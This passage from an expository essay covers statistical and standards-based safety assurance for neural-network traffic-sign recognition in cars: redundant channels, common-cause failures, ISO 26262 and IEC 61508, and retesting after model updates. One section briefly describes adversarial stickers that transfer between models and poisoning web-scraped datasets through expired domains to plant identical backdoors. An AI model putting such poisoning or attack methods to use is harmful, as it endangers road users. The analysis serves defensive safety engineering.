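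Even with better statistics, random tests can't measure the risk from deliberate attacks. Nessler and colleagues accept this, and they rank protection against attacks below the statistical quality of the system. That ranking suits a furnace camera in a locked building better than a camera that reads signs on public roads, where attackers can reach the signs.

### Two channels instead of one

Redundancy can make a very low failure rate easier to support. Suppose two channels each fail on one demand in 10,000. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is

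10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or one in 100 million. Showing at 95% confidence that one channel meets its limit takes 30,000 samples without a failure. Testing the pair directly against 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million.

Without independence, the calculation becomes

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

To reach 10⁻⁸, B may fail on only one in 10,000 of the demands on which A has failed. Showing this by testing takes 30,000 failures of A, with B working every time. Since A fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting that many failures at random takes 300 million demands, as many as testing the whole system directly. The carmaker therefore has to support independence mainly with arguments about the design, for example that the channels use different sensors and data.

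Separately designed channels can still be prone to fail in the same conditions, as the 27 versions of one program were. Suppose 1% of signs stand in fog, and each channel misses 1% of those signs and no others. Each channel then misses one sign in 10,000 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both channels miss one foggy sign in 10,000, or one in a million of all signs. That is 100 times the one in 100 million found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

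An attack that fools both channels has the same effect. If it occurs on one demand in a million and always works, it raises the joint failure rate from 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁶, however reliable the channels are otherwise. Two neural networks processing the same image are especially vulnerable to such attacks. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that adversarial examples often transfer between models built for the same data. They also describe how an attacker can cheaply buy expired web domains and replace images in large public datasets. If both networks were trained on such a dataset, poisoning it once could plant the same backdoor in each.

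Checking the camera against radar would not help much, since radar can't read signs. A map would be better because a sticker on a sign doesn't change the map. But a map may lack a new or temporary sign, and an attacker could choose one of those for the sticker.

The rule for combining the channels also affects which attacks are easier. If the car stops when either channel reports a sign, an attacker who wants it to run a stop sign must defeat both channels, but one who wants it to brake for no reason needs to fool only the camera. If the car stops only when both channels agree, it becomes harder to cause a false stop but easier to make the car miss a sign.

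ISO 26262 lets two grade B components serve a grade D function, which contradicts the 2023 survey's claim that each component must meet the standard in isolation. An analysis must find no shared cause of failure, and engineers must still test the combined function to grade D. IEC 61508 also lets a manufacturer claim at most one level higher for two sufficiently independent elements than for either alone. TR 5469 expressly covers conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment.

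A narrower version of the survey's claim is correct. If an attack fools both channels, the second channel adds no protection against it, so the carmaker can't count that channel when assessing the attack.

### Retesting after the model changes

An assurance case describes one version of a system. When the system changes, IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis, in which engineers work out what the change could affect and repeat the corresponding checks. This works well for ordinary software, where a change to the display may not affect the braking code. Retraining a neural network can change its answer to any input, so the carmaker usually has to repeat all the tests.

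Nessler and colleagues distinguish between locked systems, which change only with a new release, systems with frequent supervised updates, and systems that keep learning in use. Their testing method is meant mainly for locked systems, though they think a few controlled updates between full assessments may be possible under certain conditions. The aviation draft similarly excludes models that learn in service.

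Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets a medical device manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. Both arrangements reduce the number of approvals, but the provider or manufacturer still has to run the tests. CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity has a clause on which events in a system's life require new security tests.

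Companies can reduce the work by making fewer updates, or by comparing the new model with the old one. The new model's failure rate is at most

old failure rate + P(new model wrong and old model right)

An input can count towards the second term only if the two models give different answers. Suppose the fleet has recorded three million random, independent sign encounters since training finished, and the models disagree on 300. People then have to check only those 300. If the new model is not wrong on any of them where the old one was right, the carmaker has 95% confidence that the update added less than one failure per million encounters.

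This requires fewer labels but just as many recordings, and the carmaker must already know the old model's failure rate. The allowances also add up, so twelve monthly updates could add twelve failures per million. To have 95% confidence in all twelve comparisons together, the carmaker must correct for making several comparisons, as a team that tests twenty models must, and each comparison then takes about 5.5 million encounters.

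Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the harm if the update is bad, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. If 100 cars each pass ten stop signs a day and miss none for three days, that shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

The comparison also doesn't measure resistance to attacks. Two models can agree on all three million recorded signs and still differ on a sign with a sticker, so a sticker that failed against the old model may work against the new one. The carmaker therefore has to repeat the attack trials for each new version, including a search for new stickers designed against it.
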